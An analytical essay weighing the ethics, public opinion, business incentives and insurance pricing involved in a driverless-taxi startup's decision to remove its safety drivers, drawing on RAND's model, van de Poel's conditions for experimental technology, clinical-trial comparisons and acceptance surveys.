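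In the cruder version of RAND's model, delaying the entire US industry by one year leads to about 27,000 additional deaths by 2070, or 73 for each day of delay. If a startup's extra year of testing delayed the industry by even one day, the harm would be serious. But if other companies carry on regardless, the startup's delay causes almost no additional deaths, however many people die on the roads that year.

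The argument is stronger when a startup would do something its rivals would not. It might have a much cheaper system that could serve towns where its rivals would lose money, or plan to operate in a country that no other company wants to enter. It might also prove that a new technical approach works, so that others copy it. The argument was stronger for the first companies in the field too, since nobody else was about to launch. The leading company now also has the most evidence of safety, so the argument is weakest for the companies that know least about their own safety.

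A late entrant may take some of its passengers from other driverless services rather than from human drivers. Suppose half of its passengers would otherwise have driven or taken an ordinary taxi, and the other half would have used a rival driverless service that injures 80% fewer people per mile than human drivers do. The average injury rate of the rides it replaces is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 times the human rate. Its cars would have to be at least 40% safer than human drivers to avoid increasing injuries.

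### What happens over ten million miles

The hypothetical startup would take two years to drive 10 million miles. The table shows the expected harm over that distance at 2024 US rates.

| Over 10 million miles | Expected deaths | Expected people injured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human drivers | 0.12 | 7.4 |
| A system twice as safe | 0.06 | 3.7 |
| A system five times as dangerous | 0.6 | 37 |

If the system is good, launching it two years early saves 0.06 lives, or one life for every 17 startups in the same position. If the system is bad, launching adds about 0.48 deaths. Even then, the company has a 55% chance of killing nobody, and might conclude that it was right to launch.

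A founder who says that a small fleet can't do much harm is thinking only of deaths. The injuries are less negligible. Over the same distance, the bad system would injure about 30 more people than human drivers would, while the good one would injure about four fewer.

Still, both direct effects are tiny compared with any effect on the industry as a whole. In the cruder version of RAND's model, bringing the whole industry forward by about 70 seconds would also save 0.06 lives, and delaying it by about nine minutes would also cause 0.48 extra deaths. For a small fleet, the lives-lost argument therefore depends almost entirely on how an early launch affects later years.

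That effect could be good or bad. The startup would save 73 lives if it discovered something that brought safe driverless cars to everyone a day sooner, but the same number of people would die if one of its cars killed somebody and the public reaction delayed every company by a day. Kalra herself warned that a backlash could stop the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all.

Nobody can measure these effects in advance, so a company can choose numbers that favour its plans. It might claim a one in a thousand chance of speeding up the industry by a month, which is worth about two lives on paper and outweighs every harm in the table. A critic could claim the same chance of a month's delay and reach the opposite conclusion. A company that launches a bad system will cause injuries within two years, and those injuries don't depend on guesses about 2070.

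The direct harm also stays small only while the fleet is small. Over a billion miles a year, the system that is five times as dangerous as human drivers would kill about 48 more people than they would and injure about 3,000 more.

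## The objection that other road users never agreed to the risk

A launch that reduces total deaths may still endanger a pedestrian whom nobody asked. Minimising total harm takes no account of informed consent, as Menon (2017) points out, or of who is responsible for a risk. The objection has four steps:

1. Launching without confident evidence of safety is an experiment.
2. An experiment that puts people at risk needs their consent or an independent review.
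3. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers have not consented, and often nobody independent has reviewed the launch.
4. The launch therefore wrongs them, even if the expected harm is low and nobody gets hurt.

*Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) supports the first step by arguing that testing driverless cars on public roads meets the definition of research in the Common Rule, the US regulation that protects people in federally funded studies. The regulation doesn't legally apply, because companies mostly pay for their own testing, but the paper treats it as a statement of widely accepted ethics.

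A company that says driverless miles will make its system improve faster can't easily claim that its taxi service is a product, not an experiment. A founder who says the company has to launch in order to learn has accepted that the launch is an experiment.

The second step is an appeal to consistency. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) notes that society would have insisted on a decade of trials for a revolutionary cancer drug but let Apple sell the iPhone without any. A driverless car can kill people, so it seems more like the drug.

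Even medicine doesn't always require consent. Researchers who study emergency treatment can't ask an unconscious patient for it, so US rules let a review board approve such studies case by case if the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish the results afterwards. A lack of consent doesn't by itself make a launch wrong, but other safeguards have to take its place.

### Why each person can't have a veto

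Passengers can decide whether to get in, but a company can't ask everyone its cars might meet for consent. Mollen (2025) argues in *Prototype Ethics* that researchers can't respect informed consent or a right to withdraw in road tests without severely altering the tests. The startup also couldn't give people the information they would need to consent, because it doesn't know its own crash rate.

If every road user had to agree, a single refusal would block the launch, however large the benefit. The same rule would ban human driving. Learner drivers also put other people at risk in order to learn. Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights* that an unqualified right not to be exposed to risk would have "entirely implausible consequences". Such a right would also support the case for launching, since a pedestrian who wants safer driverless cars never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers.

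One way to preserve the right is to ignore risks below a certain probability. Suppose the hypothetical startup runs its 100 cars in a city of a million people, and they are five times as dangerous as the average car. They would cause about 0.3 deaths a year, so a resident's yearly chance of dying in a crash with one would be roughly 1 in 3.4 million. An American's yearly chance of dying on the road is about 1 in 8,700. Almost any limit that permits ordinary traffic would permit this fleet and a hundred others like it, which together would be a serious danger.

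Most people both impose the risk of driving and bear it, which better explains why they accept human drivers. A review in the law journal Jotwell suggests that risks are easier to justify when they are reciprocal and the benefits are widely shared, and that a pedestrian who never drives is more vulnerable. A startup's risks are less reciprocal, because its investors take the profit while strangers bear much of the danger.

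The comparison with learners also helps the company less than it seems. A learner usually drives with a supervisor and may drive alone only after passing an independent test. The equivalent for a startup is testing with a safety driver, followed by an outside assessment.

Human drivers impose risks on others without their consent, and this isn't always wrong. But road users can still object if a company's launch may expose them to more danger than ordinary traffic does, the company is doing it for its own gain, and nobody independent has checked the risk.

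### Van de Poel's conditions

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, turned the objection into 16 conditions for introducing an experimental technology, meaning one that people have too little experience of using to assess its benefits and risks from that experience. He derived the conditions by comparing three sets of rules for research on people: the Nuremberg Code (which followed the Nazi experiments), the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule. The table groups the conditions by ethical principle, and its last column applies them to the startup.

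| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions | What the startup would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid harm | No other reasonable way to learn about the risks remains; somebody monitors them; the experiment grows gradually, contains harm, stays flexible, preserves society's resilience and can stop | Use simulation, test tracks and supervised miles first, then start with a few cars it can withdraw |
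| Do good | Social benefits are a reasonable expectation; responsibilities are clear | Explain what the public gains and who can stop the cars |
| Respect autonomy | Those affected know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw; a democratically legitimate body approves it | Tell residents where the cars run, listen to them and get a public authority's approval |
| Be fair | Vulnerable people get extra protection, a particular benefit or no exposure; hazards and benefits fall fairly; harm is reversible or victims get compensation | Take extra care near schools and pay injured people promptly |

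The condition about other ways to learn is probably the most useful for a startup. A company fails this condition if it removes its safety drivers while supervised driving is still revealing serious faults, however good its cars later become.

The right to withdraw is the hardest condition to meet, because a pedestrian can escape the experiment only by avoiding streets where the cars drive. A city's power to make the company leave can partly substitute for that right. Van de Poel doesn't treat the conditions as a checklist, and he accepts that strong moral reasons can override one.

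The conditions are too lenient in one respect. Van de Poel requires a reasonable expectation of social benefits but doesn't require the benefits to outweigh the risks, because he thinks people know too little about an experimental technology to weigh the two. That makes sense for a technology whose harms nobody can foresee, but the main harm from driverless cars is crashes, and their crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers.

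A company that sees a 60% chance of halving harm and a 40% chance of doubling it can reasonably think a benefit is more likely than not, even though launching would raise expected harm. A reviewer should ask the company how likely it thinks each outcome is and how much each would change harm.

### Who can agree for the public

Van de Poel replaces personal consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. Goedicke and colleagues similarly argue that a public authority's approval can do much of what community consultation does in emergency medicine. But the authority has to be properly informed, so they want companies to share detailed data about their test vehicles, especially disengagements, near misses and crashes.

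By this standard, the quality of public consent varies greatly between American states. California's DMV asks for a safety case before it issues a permit, so its approval is based on that company's evidence. A state that simply allows driverless cars has accepted the technology in general, but it may not have reviewed this startup's cars, and without a review its permission isn't informed. A startup in such a state could still pay for an outside review and publish the findings.

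A majority can also approve a risk that falls mainly on a minority. A state legislature might allow the cars for the sake of jobs and investment, even though they would drive in only one city, where residents didn't want them. Van de Poel recognises this danger, so his list also requires fairness and a say for the people affected.

Without an informed authority, the public has to rely on the company's word. A critic who had warned Uber days before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian told Streetsblog LA (2019) that every company was asking people to trust it.

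### What a drug trial has that a launch lacks

People on both sides of this dispute compare driverless cars with experimental drugs. Slotkin, the neurosurgeon who likened Waymo's results to a trial stopped early for overwhelming benefit, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that if road deaths were a disease, "we would have declared war".

*Driving Intelligence* (Bishop and Seiberth, 2026) takes a critical look at the industry. One of the two writers made the opposite comparison, that so many deaths would have halted a drug trial, but concedes in the passage quoted in *AI vs. Human Drivers* that the two kinds of test are not legally equivalent.

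Neither comparison handles the control group properly. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a control group that gets another treatment. If 200 of 10,000 patients die on the drug and 300 of 10,000 in the control group, the drug has probably saved about 100 lives. The argument for halting counts deaths without a control group, which would make this drug look lethal.

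Slotkin's argument uses a human benchmark calculated from crash records, which is a weaker comparison than a randomised control group. A startup could create such a group by randomly assigning each ride request to a driverless car or a human driver. That trial would need even more miles than a test against a fixed benchmark, because chance would affect the crash counts of both groups.

It also matters what the startup's cars are compared with. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers generally have to test a new treatment against the best proven one. If a rival's driverless taxis already have a good safety record in a city, a startup that launches there later should arguably have to match them and not just human drivers.

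Trials also have stopping rules, in which researchers decide in advance how strong the evidence must be to stop for benefit or for harm. They usually require stronger evidence early on. If they checked a useless drug at five evenly spaced points and used the ordinary 5% threshold each time, they would have about a 14% chance of wrongly finding an effect. Slotkin judged Waymo's data after seeing how good they looked. The reduction in serious injuries is so large that it would probably pass a strict rule anyway, but the same can't be said of deaths, which are much rarer.

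Whether a death should stop a drug trial depends partly on who is taking part. Patients with advanced cancer may die whatever drug they take, so a death among healthy volunteers is much more alarming. One reader of *AI vs. Human Drivers* recalls a British trial that researchers halted immediately after the drug caused organ failure in about six healthy young men.

Pedestrians resemble healthy volunteers in a medical trial in that they aren't ill and hoping for a cure, but they never agreed to take part. Like patients, however, they already face a danger that the new technology might reduce. Bishop and Seiberth's comparison with healthy volunteers is therefore more persuasive for a system that may be worse than human drivers than for one with a good record.

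Many large clinical trials have an independent committee that sees the results as they come in and can recommend stopping. A startup usually judges its own results, and an NHTSA investigation may take more than a year. An independent committee would cost little compared with a fleet of cars, and a company could appoint one without waiting for a law.

### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

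Launching a dangerous system and holding back a good one can both lead to deaths. Many people think launching the dangerous one is worse even when the number of deaths is the same, because the company caused those deaths. Medical ethicists make a similar distinction between non-maleficence, the duty not to inflict harm, and beneficence, which includes preventing harm that comes from elsewhere.

This distinction affects how sure the company has to be. Suppose again that its cars cause either half as much harm as human drivers or twice as much. In the good case, launching prevents half a unit of harm, and in the bad case it adds a whole unit. If adding harm is w times as bad as failing to prevent it, launching is justified only when

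p × 0.5 > (1 − p) × 1 × w

where p is the probability that the cars are the safer kind.

| How much worse it is to add harm than to fail to prevent it | How sure the company must be that its cars are safer |
| --- | --- |
| Equally bad | 67% |
| 2 times | 80% |
| 5 times | 91% |
| 10 times | 95% |

In this example, requiring the company to be 95% sure means treating added harm as almost ten times as bad as harm the company fails to prevent. A factor that large is hard to justify for a regulator, whose job is to protect everyone on the road. If a regulator bans a system it knows to be safer, it stops somebody else from preventing deaths, which is worse than failing to help. Giving added harm some extra weight is more reasonable for a startup, which has no general duty to prevent other people's crashes but does have a duty not to cause them.

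The extra weight should apply only to added harm, not to every death the cars cause. A fleet five times as safe as human drivers still kills one person for every five that human drivers would have killed. If each death it causes counted ten times as much as a death it prevents, the fleet could never launch, and pedestrians would still face human drivers, who are five times as dangerous. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for driverless crashes may delay systems that would substantially reduce risk.

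### When pedestrians pay for passengers' safety

Consent matters more when one group gains and another loses. Koopman imagines a world in which affluent passengers face no risk of death in driverless taxis, while the risk to less affluent pedestrians triples. About 22,600 pedestrians would die each year, three times the number in 2022. If nobody else died, total deaths would still fall by about 44% from today's level of around 40,000.

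About 32,500 fewer passengers, drivers and others would die, but 15,000 more pedestrians would die. Many people would be safer overall because they ride more than they walk. A person would be worse off only if walking accounts for more than a third of their present risk of dying on the road. If everyone travelled the same way, they might all accept the new system. It would be unfair because some people walk a lot and either can't afford the taxis or are too young to use them alone.

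Compensation would help injured pedestrians, but it wouldn't reduce the risk to pedestrians or bring back those who are killed. People also disagree about what society owes the victims of risky but useful activities. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) finds that even within contractualism, the theory that people should live by principles nobody could reasonably reject, the answer depends on how the theory handles risk.

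Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, points out that the makers of self-driving cars can program in advance how their cars distribute risk, whereas a human driver makes a split-second choice that people usually judge afterwards. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room may have to drive closer to oncoming traffic, which puts its passengers at greater risk.

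When the startup can't protect the passengers and the cyclist equally, it has a good reason to favour the cyclist, because only the passengers chose the ride. Passengers may accept this more readily than companies expect. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of Germans how driverless cars should behave in ordinary traffic, and found that participants were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. People may be less willing to take those risks in a moving car than in a survey, but the result counts against assuming that customers always want their own safety to come first.

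It is also unfair, Goedicke and colleagues argue, that the public bears the risk of testing while the company keeps most of what it learns. If ten companies each discover the same dangerous situation separately, the public faces that danger ten times. If companies shared these findings, a startup would lose some competitive advantage, but it could learn from its rivals' near misses before its own cars met the same situation.

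### Drunk robots

If it is wrong to impose unnecessary risks on strangers, the objection will eventually apply to human drivers too. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that selling driverless cars is unethical as long as they aren't safer than human drivers. They also argue that once the cars pose less risk to third parties, a human at the wheel would be like a drunk robot, so driving by hand would be unethical and the law should eventually forbid it.

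The two philosophers repeated this argument in a Monash University (2018) submission to Australia's National Transport Commission. The Commission had excluded ethics from its consultation on safety rules. They say people have much less right to risk other people's lives than to risk their own. People tolerate ordinary driving because they need transport, but they resent avoidable danger, as the support for drink-driving laws shows. A safer automated driving system would make much of the danger from human driving avoidable.

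Courts might act before legislators do. Sparrow and Howard expect that a pedestrian could one day sue a driver who took control of a car whose self-driving system was much less likely to crash. They accept that an immediate ban on human driving is unrealistic, partly because people keep their cars for about a decade.

Another question is which human drivers the cars have to beat. Suppose nine drivers each have a crash rate of 0.5 and a reckless tenth has a rate of 5.5, so the average is 1. Driverless cars with a rate of 0.8 would reduce crashes by 20% if they replaced all ten, but they would crash more often than nine of them. A utilitarian would introduce the cars. Someone who thinks it wrong to trade one person's safety for another's might wait until the cars were safer than most drivers, or even the best.

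Sparrow and Howard side with the utilitarians on public policy and expect engineers to close the gap quickly. The average matters more to a pedestrian anyway, because she meets the reckless driver as well as the other nine. The careful drivers also benefit when the reckless one stops driving, which may offset part of their own extra risk.

A startup can't yet tell whether its cars meet Sparrow and Howard's condition for selling them. Similarly, someone who has had several drinks may be unable to tell whether they are over the limit. They shouldn't drive, even though they might be fine, because they can usually get home another way. This suggests that a startup shouldn't launch while it can still learn from supervised driving. The comparison gets weaker once the company has used up its other ways of testing, because more waiting would then tell it little about whether its cars are safe.

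## How much safety the public demands

Most people tell researchers that they would accept a driverless car only if it were much safer than a human driver. This demand affects a launch whether or not it is reasonable, because the public includes the company's customers, the pedestrians its cars will meet and the voters who elect its regulators.

### Four to five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, measured how much safety people demand without asking them for a number. They surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China. This was a convenience sample, according to Insurance Journal (2018), so it may not represent the city. About half the participants judged only human-driven cars, and the rest only self-driving cars.

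Each person rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". In both groups, fewer people accepted a risk as it became more frequent. The researchers fitted a curve to each group's answers and compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups would accept. By this measure, people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

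Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 South Koreans in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, and the result held. For deaths, the factor was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries, it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

The Tianjin study also produced a much more extreme figure, with half the participants wanting the risk from self-driving cars to be about a hundredth of the current traffic risk. Most of that demand isn't specific to self-driving cars. By the second paper's figures, China's actual road death rate was 376 times what half the Chinese participants would accept from self-driving cars, and about 90 times what half would accept from *human-driven* cars. Participants were rejecting a level of risk they live with every day. The ratio between the two kinds of car is therefore more useful than either absolute limit, since enforcing either limit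 would mean banning driving altogether.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

*Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) surveyed US drivers online. Most rated themselves safer than average. Most also wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they rated themselves before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one or allow them on public roads.

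Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested this explanation in three studies. In the first, 1,745 Americans estimated what share of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. Half the participants then said how safe a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and the other half answered the same question about a human Uber driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People who rated their own driving more highly demanded more safety.

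That scale had no option for worse than average, so in the second study 896 people ranked themselves among US drivers. The median participant claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers.

In the third study, researchers tried to correct the error by telling about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants put themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human taxi drivers, but showed no detectable change in what they demanded of self-driving cars. Across both groups, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%.

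### Which demands are reasonable

Many drivers are clearly overconfident. According to Carey, in *AAA Report*, a 2025 AAA Foundation survey found that most drivers think they are safer than everyone else, while 38% admit to reading messages at the wheel. A driver who really is careful has a good reason not to hand over to an average machine, but only in a car she would otherwise drive. The reason doesn't apply to a taxi, where somebody else would be driving anyway, or to the question of which cars other people may use.

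Overconfidence probably explains less of the demand than it seems to, because correcting it changed so little. Liu, Wang and Vincent also ran an experiment with 292 Chinese students, who accepted less risk from a self-driving car than from a taxi driver, even though both were described as having the safety record of an average human driver. The 207 students with no driving experience could hardly have been overrating their own record.

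A second explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. This looks like a bias if the algorithm and the person are known to be equally safe. Among the students, however, lower trust explained the lower acceptance of risk, and stronger fear did not. They may not have believed that the car was as safe as described. That disbelief is sensible when a startup has no driverless record, and the company should answer it with evidence instead of advertising.

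People also care what kind of mistake a machine makes. Koopman imagines a robotaxi hitting a child on a sled in a crosswalk because its training never covered sleds. He expects the public to have little sympathy for the "rare edge case" defence if an ordinary driver would have done better. This reaction is partly justified, because an error that no attentive human would make suggests that the whole fleet may have other undiscovered faults. But the death itself is no worse than one caused by a drunk driver.

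Shariff and colleagues add that people react especially badly when a product meant to protect them causes harm. In an experiment they cite, participants awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. A company that markets its cars mainly on safety may therefore face more anger after a crash than one that markets them on convenience.

Loss of control is a third explanation. For *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026. Three in four wanted to be able to take over manually if something went wrong, and people who had ridden in a self-driving car wanted this just as much as people who hadn't. Manual takeover is a doubtful safety feature for taxis, because some passengers are drunk, some can't drive, and one who grabs the wheel in a panic could cause a crash. A button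 that makes the car pull over would meet part of the demand with less risk.

Three in four also wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, again with no difference between riders and non-riders, which makes this demand harder to attribute to unfamiliarity with the cars. Pedestrians can also share this form of control.

### Riders and people who have never ridden

Americans still have a poor opinion of driverless cars overall. William Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in which 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. People who have ridden in one are far more positive, as Batur and Pendyala and the market research company J.D. Power (2024) also found.

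| Survey | What it measured | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, February 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, February–March 2026 | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| J.D. Power, 2024 | Confident when riding | 76% | 20% |

None of these surveys followed the same people before and after a ride, so they can't establish that trying the cars makes people trust them more. People who already trust the technology are more likely to use it, and riders are also younger, richer and better educated. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, about 25% of adults were comfortable riding alone and only 7% had ridden. Nearly all the riders could have come from the 25% who were comfortable, so the gap between riders and non-riders could exist even if riding changed nobody's mind. Riding probably does change some minds, since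 47% of riders in an earlier J.D. Power survey said they gained trust during a ride.

Even if riding does create trust, that trust is poor evidence that a startup's cars are safe. The average US vehicle is in an injury crash about once every 1.1 million miles. In a fleet five times as dangerous, a passenger on a five-mile trip would have roughly a 1 in 44,000 chance of being in one, so almost everyone would get out reassured.

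Public opinion also doesn't follow the crash record closely. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in four cities including Los Angeles, according to the insurers' study by Teoh and colleagues, reported in Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). Yet only 9% of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any mode of transport in the survey. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) notes that some residents may distrust the human drivers around the cars more than the cars themselves.

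For some people, no safety record would be enough. CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem* describes a US poll in which 42% rejected self-driving taxis even when told to assume they were 100% safe. Fear of job losses is one likely reason. The Star's *Robotaxis could see 'public backlash' amid job loss fears, study says* (2026) describes a study of 4,631 US adults in which about 85% expected widespread driverless cars to cause job losses.

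Most of these surveys are about riding in self-driving cars, but people are no happier about being near them. Only 22% of Batur and Pendyala's participants felt comfortable walking or cycling near one.

### The backlash argument

Suppose a company launches a system slightly safer than human drivers, one of its cars kills somebody in a shocking way, and legislators respond by halting the whole industry for years. During the halt, human drivers kill people whom better driverless cars would have saved, and the early launch leads to more deaths than a delay would have.

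Kalra accepts this argument despite her model's results, and told RAND that the right launch point is "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Shariff and colleagues doubt that people would keep switching to driverless cars as her model assumes. They warn that a premature launch could make people reluctant to use the cars, and that this reluctance would be very hard to reverse.

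The public's demand that self-driving cars be four to five times as safe as human drivers fits Kalra's middle range, since it means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. A startup could not show this before launch. Even for injuries, the hypothetical company with 100 cars would need about 15.6 million injury-free driverless miles to be 95% confident that its rate was no more than a quarter of the human rate. That would take just over three years.

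The threat of a backlash is a stronger reason to delay one startup than to delay the whole industry. In the cruder version of RAND's model, holding back the entire US industry for a year leads to about 27,000 more deaths by 2070, and a five-year halt leads to about 133,000. A regulator who delays everyone for a year to prevent a five-year halt therefore saves lives overall only by reducing the probability of that halt by more than about 20 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one more year of testing. Delaying a single startup leads to far fewer deaths, so even a small reduction in the risk of a halt could justify it.

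Delaying launch can't prevent shocking crashes altogether. If driverless cars covered a billion miles a year and were five times as safe as human drivers, they would still be in about three fatal crashes annually. But a company can reduce the number of crashes that an ordinary driver would have avoided. Koopman lists behaviour likely to provoke opposition even when nobody is hurt, including driving into floodwater and blocking fire engines. Removing such faults before launch would probably do more to prevent a backlash than making the cars three times as safe as human drivers on average, rather than twice as safe.

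It is also troubling to hold back a system known to save lives because voters might overreact to one crash, since other people would die whom the system would have saved. Regulators could instead explain in advance that some deaths will happen and say what would lead them to stop a fleet.

### What happened after earlier crashes

The motoring organisation AAA has asked Americans for years whether they are afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In early 2017, 78% said they were (Gajanan, 2017, *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds*). According to Shariff and colleagues, the share fell to 63% that October and rose to 73% in April 2018, the month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2025, 61% were afraid and another 26% were unsure, according to InsideEVs.

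The Uber death and a fatal Tesla crash the same month may have caused the ten-point rise in fear in 2018. But fear had fallen by 15 points during 2017 with no comparable event to explain it, and even after the crashes it was lower than in early 2017.

Surveys don't clearly show how public trust changed after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. AAA found that 15% of people would trust a self-driving car in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025, according to Kelley Blue Book. The fall could have begun before the crash, and the 2025 survey had a margin of error of 4.4 points. J.D. Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports that the company's index of public confidence rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 39 in 2024 and was still 39 in 2026, so any national loss of confidence after the crash didn't last.

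Ridership grew anyway as Waymo expanded to more cities. In Los Angeles County, 5% of residents had used a driverless taxi in the previous year, while 28% had used Uber, Lyft or a similar service. A small minority of people can fill a small fleet, so a company can grow for some time while most people distrust it.

Officials also distinguished between companies. Arizona suspended Uber's tests and California suspended Cruise's permits, but Waymo continued to operate in both states. This is evidence against the prediction that one crash will stop every company, but there are only two cases, and both happened when driverless cars were rare. A death caused by an obvious fault in a national fleet might provoke a much broader response. Opposition can also build without a crash. The Star reports that San Diego's transit board filed a protest to slow Waymo's arrival there.

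## Business reasons to launch early and to wait

Testing for longer costs money that a startup may not have. Suppose the hypothetical company with 100 cars has $90 million in the bank and spends $60 million a year, including $10 million on safety drivers. It can keep testing for 18 months. If it launches now, it saves the safety drivers' wages and earns fares. At $3 a mile, with passengers on board for half of its 5 million miles a year, the fares come to $7.5 million a year. Its money then lasts about 25 months.

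The extra seven months help, but not enough for the company to prove that its cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars injure people at half the human rate, the company needs about five years of driverless operation for a good chance of proving it. It will need new investors long before then, whether or not it launches.

Fares didn't cover the costs of a much larger company either. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, lost more than $10 billion from 2016 to 2024 and took in less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

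The main financial reason to launch early is to persuade investors to keep funding the company. An investor can ride in a driverless taxi, but can't easily judge whether a simulated crash rate is realistic. This gives a founder a reason to remove the safety drivers in time for the next funding round, even if the evidence of safety hasn't improved. A company could reduce this pressure by promising investors different milestones, such as passing an outside safety audit.

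Collecting driving data is a weaker reason to launch early, because a company can collect most of what its engineers need with a safety driver on board. An early launch may also let a company rent the best depots in a city or sign up a ride-hailing app before a rival does. But passengers can switch apps in seconds. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022, earlier than most of its rivals. GM (2024) later cited "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market" as one reason to stop funding Cruise.

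### What an early launch puts at risk

A driverless company that finds a dangerous fault in one car may have to stop all of them, because they run the same software. It then earns nothing until its engineers fix the fault and regulators accept the fix. Losing a permit has the same effect. A taxi firm, by contrast, can dismiss one reckless driver and keep the others working. A large carmaker can survive a shutdown on its other products, but a startup with a permit for one city loses its whole income.

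The company also takes on liability that drivers used to carry. When a person causes a crash, the victim usually claims against that driver's insurance. When a driverless taxi causes one, the victim claims against the company that built or runs it, and a startup often does both. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* cites an insurance study that counted nine property-damage claims and two injury claims against Waymo over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. A startup whose cars were only as safe as human drivers and drove about five million miles a year should therefore expect about 15 property-damage claims and five injury claims a year. The startup would face all of those claims itself, whereas claims against private motorists would be spread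 over their separate insurance policies.

These risks deter a rich company much more than a poor one. Suppose a startup has a 20% chance of surviving if it waits. If it launches, it has a 50% chance of surviving if it avoids a serious crash, which would close it. Launching improves its chance of survival if the chance of such a crash is below 60%. An established company might have a 95% chance of surviving if it waits and 97% if it launches without a serious crash. It has a better chance of surviving if it waits when the chance of a serious crash is above about 2%.

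A startup's founders and investors can't lose more than they put in, so launching early can be a sensible gamble for them even when it is a bad one for everybody else. If the startup goes bankrupt after a crash, the victims may have to rely on whatever insurance it bought.

### How an insurer could price a system with few miles

Insurers could discourage reckless launches by charging more for them, but they need some way to tell which launches are reckless. A new company has hardly any claims to go on. Actuaries deal with thin records by blending a customer's own crash rate with the average for a group:

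estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group average

Z is the weight the insurer gives to the customer's own record. In a standard version, Z = m / (m + K), where m is the number of miles driven. K is larger when chance affects the records more, and smaller when customers differ more in how risky they are.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies this to 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026, an average of 5.59 per million miles. Waymo had to report these crashes to NHTSA regardless of who was at fault.

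| City | Miles driven (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's own record | Blended estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.9 | 46% | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 7.0 | 39% | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.2 | 32% | 6.1 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.2 | 12% | 6.1 |

Austin's crash rate was 40% higher than Los Angeles's, but the two cities get the same estimate because Austin's record is so short.

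These weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, which would give the startup's own record a weight of 8% after one year and 50% after 11 years. The true weights could be higher, because companies probably differ from each other more than Waymo's cities do, or lower, because insurance claims are only about a tenth as common as these crashes.

The choice of comparison group is a bigger problem. An insurer can use Waymo's record in Phoenix to help price Waymo's coverage in Austin, but a new company has no record in another city. The paper suggests also using claims against human drivers in similar areas and against drivers of the newest cars. Neither shows how well the startup's software drives. An insurer that relied on them would charge a careful startup and a careless one about the same at launch, when the difference matters most. To distinguish between them, the insurer would itself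 have to examine each company's safety case and testing.

To estimate Waymo's crash rate in a new city, the paper proposes a machine-learning model that compares cities by their roads, population, pedestrians and past crashes, and relies most on data from the most similar ones. In the model, Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix, while Boston and Miami resemble San Francisco. The upper end of the 95% range for Waymo's crash rate is 19 times the lower end in Denver, 58 times in Boston and about 250 times in Miami. An insurer would probably charge extra for that much uncertainty or limit what it covers.

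The central estimates for the new cities, around one crash per million miles, are too low to use. Waymo's rate was at least 2.9 in all four existing cities, and the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. How the estimates change with new data is more informative. Three crashes in the first million miles would triple the estimate for Miami but raise Denver's by only about 80%. So a startup's premium in an unfamiliar city could depend heavily on early luck.

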